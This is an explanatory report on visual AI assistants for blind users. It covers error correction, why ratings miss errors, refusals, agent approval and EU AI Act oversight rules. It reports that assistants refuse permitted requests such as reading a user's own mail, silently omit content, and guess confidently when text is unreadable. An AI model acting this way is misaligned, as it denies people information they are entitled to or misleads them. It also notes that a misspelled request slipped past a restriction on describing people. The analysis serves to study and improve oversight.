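Users can ignore a wrong answer without any special feature, but getting the assistant to correct it can be difficult. One participant interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues had Be My AI describe a photo of them on a nature trail, and it identified their white cane as a hiking pole. When they asked whether it was a hiking pole, a blind cane or a white cane, the answer was still a hiking pole. The participant easily noticed the error because they knew what they were holding, but they didn't know how to make the app correct it.

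When Be My AI misread another participant's work extension, the participant pointed out the mistake and got an apology. They like giving such feedback because "as a user I have the power to improve it." That may be too hopeful, because when Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues ran their study, Be My AI didn't carry a user's preferences over to the next session. What people told it could only affect the current conversation, so a colleague who photographed the same phone could well have heard the same wrong number.

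A sighted helper can notice errors the user can't, and the user can still make the decisions. One of Alharbi's participants said that when someone reads them a form, the two go back and forth, and the participant doesn't let the reader take over. Helpers can also teach users where an assistant is weak. Another participant checked answers with their partner and learned that text recognition struggles with colorful packaging. But a friend or volunteer sees only what the user shows them, and is no better able than the user to get the model fixed.

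### Why ratings are a weak signal

Developers need to know about errors before they can fix them, and user ratings are the easiest way to find out. In the Maryland lab session, the researchers asked participants to find an exit door with Be My AI and give one-word feedback on its descriptions. Ten of the 11 tried this, and eight replied with something like "helpful" or "great," although some of them hadn't found the description helpful enough. One woman said "helpful" even though she hadn't found the door from the app's responses alone.

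Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues suggest that participants may have wanted to stay positive about the technology they were testing. People at home have less reason to be polite. The description may also have helped the woman a little without getting her to the door. A single word can't convey that, as another participant pointed out: "if I just say helpful, okay, helpful on what?"

Be My AI's own rating buttons had a similar problem. They appeared only at the end of a chat, and the Maryland conversations lasted up to 21 turns. A developer who saw a thumbs-down after a long chat wouldn't know which answer was wrong.

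The bigger problem is that users can't report errors they haven't noticed. A few Maryland participants accepted wrong answers about things like microwave control panels and washing machine knobs, which were hard for them to check. In the VisionPal study, participants gave one of the two lowest trust ratings only 26 times, but researchers who compared the answers with the photos found 122 that contained something false. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because participants rated whole uses of the app and left some unrated. Still, a developer who looked only at the ratings would have missed most of the errors.

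Ratings can even favor the worse of two models. Suppose users complain about every error they notice and nothing else:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 1,000 | 100 | 120 |
| Share that users notice | 50% | 25% |
| Complaints | 50 | 30 |

If Model B makes 20% more errors than Model A but gets 40% fewer complaints because its errors sound more plausible, a developer who chooses between them by counting complaints would release Model B.

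The remedy is to have sighted people check a sample of the answers against the photos, as the VisionPal researchers did. This costs money and reduces users' privacy somewhat, since their photos often show their mail, medicines or faces. A company would therefore need their consent.

### Does training reward plausible answers?

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that a similar problem arises earlier, when developers train the models. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer helpful-sounding ones over "I am unsure," training on their ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback) may teach the model to guess confidently. The researchers think this probably explains why VisionPal's opening descriptions were so much more accurate than its answers to follow-up questions.

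The study doesn't test whether the model's training explains the gap between its descriptions and its follow-up answers. The same trained model produced both, so training can explain the gap only if it affected the two tasks differently. The researchers argue that it did, but a simpler explanation is that the follow-up questions may have been harder. The model could choose what to mention in a one-sentence description, whereas users then asked about details such as small print.

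VisionPal's tendency to answer confidently when text was unreadable fits the hypothesis better. The experiment by Huh and colleagues suggests how this tendency could develop. Its blind and low-vision raters scored the least accurate source as highly as the others, so training on their ratings would have done little to discourage false answers.

That experiment didn't train a model, though. A direct test would compare the same model before and after this kind of training, using blind people's photos and questions.

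Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues point out that blind people have little say in how developers train and evaluate models, and want developers to collect blind users' feedback. Because blind users know best whether an answer was useful but can't always tell whether it was true, developers need both their judgment and that of someone who can compare the answer with the picture. The researchers allow for this by proposing that developers also collect feedback from sighted assistants, along with reasons why an exchange went well.

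### What providers do

One way providers try to limit the harm is by ruling out dangerous uses. Be My AI's terms, as quoted by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, state that it is "not designed or intended to be used as a mobility aid." Participants in their study still asked it to locate things. Some of these requests were harmless, such as searching a shelf or a fridge, but the terms can do little to protect someone who is looking for a door.

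Companies also test with blind users. Be My AI was open only to beta testers when Alharbi and colleagues did their interviews in 2023, and Be My Eyes asked users to "keep telling us about your experiences, positive and negative." This is more than much of the research in the field does. Alharbi and colleagues cite a review in which 82% of studies of smart assistive devices didn't involve blind people.

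Testers can report only the errors they run into, so it matters who they are. One of Alharbi's participants had a T-shirt picturing an Apsara, a dancer from Cambodian tradition, and Seeing AI described her as an animal. Another tried to read an edition of the Quran with Arabic and English side by side. Seeing AI didn't support Arabic, and the Arabic text seemed to stop it from capturing the English as well. A third spent about six minutes finding the barcode on a product from a Mexican grocery, and then Seeing AI didn't recognize it. These tools are now old, but a test group without such users would miss the same kinds of failure in a new one.

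Reporting an error takes effort, and users often don't know whether it does any good. Alharbi and colleagues found it unclear where or how to give feedback on some apps. One participant described having to find the feedback form and get out a Bluetooth keyboard, because typing on the screen is slow and dictation makes mistakes. That participant would rather have companies pay them for an interview. Another was happy to rate Be My Eyes volunteers after each call but said that a request after every Seeing AI scan "would drive me crazy." This second participant understood how ratings keep volunteers accountable but didn't see how anyone would hold an automated app accountable.

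Alharbi and colleagues propose audits in which companies pay disabled people to find errors and then report the resulting changes. Users would then have more reason to report errors and could learn whether a known fault still exists. The audits would work best if sighted people also checked the answers, since the auditors could otherwise miss the same errors as other users.

The volunteers at Be My Eyes are a real safeguard too, but usually only for users who already have a reason to call.

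### When the assistant refuses

A wrong answer is hard for users to notice, but easy to override once they notice it. When the assistant refuses to answer, users know at once that something has gone wrong but may have no way to get the information.

One VisionPal participant, a man with low vision, photographed a letter detailing his salary payments, and the app read all of it to him. When another man with low vision asked about similar details on his mail, the app refused. Refusals also depended on wording. One participant accidentally got past the restriction on describing people when he misspelled his request as "Discord a man there."

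Some refusals have good reasons. An assistant can't tell whether a letter belongs to the person holding the phone. Strangers in a photo haven't agreed to let an AI model analyze their faces, and wearable cameras make it easy to photograph many of them. A model may also guess someone's gender wrong and lead the user to embarrass or offend that person. A developer with hundreds of millions of users may reasonably prefer a cautious rule to judging each case.

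The case against refusals is strongest for a person's own mail. A sighted person can read the letter themselves. A blind person who gets a refusal may have to show a letter stating their salary to a relative or a stranger, so a rule meant to protect privacy can reduce it. The refusal doesn't keep the letter from the company that runs the model either, because the app has already sent the photo. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues call such refusals "artificial barriers."

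The same objection applies to silent omissions, which are worse because the user may not know about them. One Maryland participant found that the AI had left out parts of an image as "inappropriate." He wanted it to describe everything visible as neutrally as possible, and started asking for details piece by piece to get around the filtering.

A reasonable rule would be to describe whatever a sighted person in the same place could see, and refuse to reveal what they couldn't, such as a stranger's name. The assistant would then read the letter and describe the man but not identify him. This wouldn't prevent every misuse. A thief could have a stolen letter read aloud, though a sighted thief could read it without help. For sensitive content, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recommend a warning that doesn't block access, which would leave the decision to the user.

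### When the assistant acts for the user

Some AI systems, called agents, can also take actions such as filling in a form or placing an order. A common safeguard is to ask the user to approve each important step. For a blind user, this works only if the request contains information they can check.

Suppose someone photographs an empty can and asks an agent to order another. The agent misreads the label and asks, "Shall I order the canned peaches?" If the user doesn't remember what was in the can, their approval provides no oversight, because the question is based on the same misreading.

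Approval is more useful when the user can inspect the action without relying on the agent. A blind person can use a screen reader to check the product, quantity and price on the shop's own order page. This would show that the agent had ordered six cans instead of one, but not that it had misread the label. This check isn't available when the page or form doesn't work with a screen reader, like the tax forms in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey.

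Being able to undo actions also matters more with agents, because a user can ignore a wrong description but may not discover a wrong order until it arrives.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is a law that sets stricter rules for AI systems it classes as "high-risk." Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

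- understand what it can and can't do, and detect when it malfunctions
- stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output," which the law calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button

The last two are easy with a visual assistant that only describes things, because the user can ignore the answer or close the app. Detecting errors is hard, and being aware of automation bias is of limited help when the user can't tell two cans apart by touch.

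The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the law focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Both matter a great deal for a blind user. An assistant that reads out a guess in the same voice as a clear label encourages over-reliance, and a user who is home alone with a pill bottle has fewer ways to check.

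Article 14 also assumes that an organization deploys the system and assigns people to oversee it. At home, the only person there to oversee an assistant is usually the one who depends on its answer. If the law did apply, "effectively overseen" ought to mean that people can use the tools for spotting errors without sight, but Article 14 doesn't mention this.

### Does a visual assistant count as high-risk?

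An ordinary visual assistant that describes photos for the public probably isn't high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two routes into the high-risk category, one for uses listed in an annex to the law and one for certain regulated products.

The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes uses in hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. It doesn't mention describing scenes to blind people. The closest entry is emotion recognition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count inferring that someone is happy from their smile as emotion recognition, but not just noting that they are smiling. This applies even if only the user hears the result. For example, the guidelines include a smartwatch that tracks its wearer's mood.

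This could discourage a feature that some blind people want. One VisionPal participant complained that the app wouldn't judge emotion, gender or eye color, and asked for at least a best guess with a caveat. If a company advertised an assistant for telling users how the people around them feel, that might make the assistant high-risk. Estimating gender from a face wouldn't make it high-risk by itself, because the draft guidelines don't treat gender as a sensitive attribute.

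The company's advertising matters because a system's classification depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* defines this as the use the provider intends, as described in its own documentation. Terms like Be My AI's statement about mobility may therefore affect an assistant's legal status as well as warn its users. This leaves a gap because people may rely on an assistant for things its documentation excludes, and Article 14 covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" only for systems that are already high-risk.

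Product regulation is a less clear route to oversight. Under EU rules, software can be a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to alleviate a disability, according to *AI Robotics in Healthcare*. That might describe an app sold specifically to compensate for blindness, but it is a much worse fit for a general chatbot that blind people also use.

Being a medical device doesn't automatically make an assistant high-risk either. A lawyer quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* says the device must also need approval from an independent assessor. In practice, this applies to roughly Class IIa and above, which excludes the lowest-risk class. The law firm Osborne Clarke is stricter, arguing that makers of software in the lowest class can't avoid high-risk status by certifying it themselves. Until regulators or courts settle this,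 a company that markets its assistant as a medical aid can't be sure that Article 14 won't apply.

No assistant has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 moved the date to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*.
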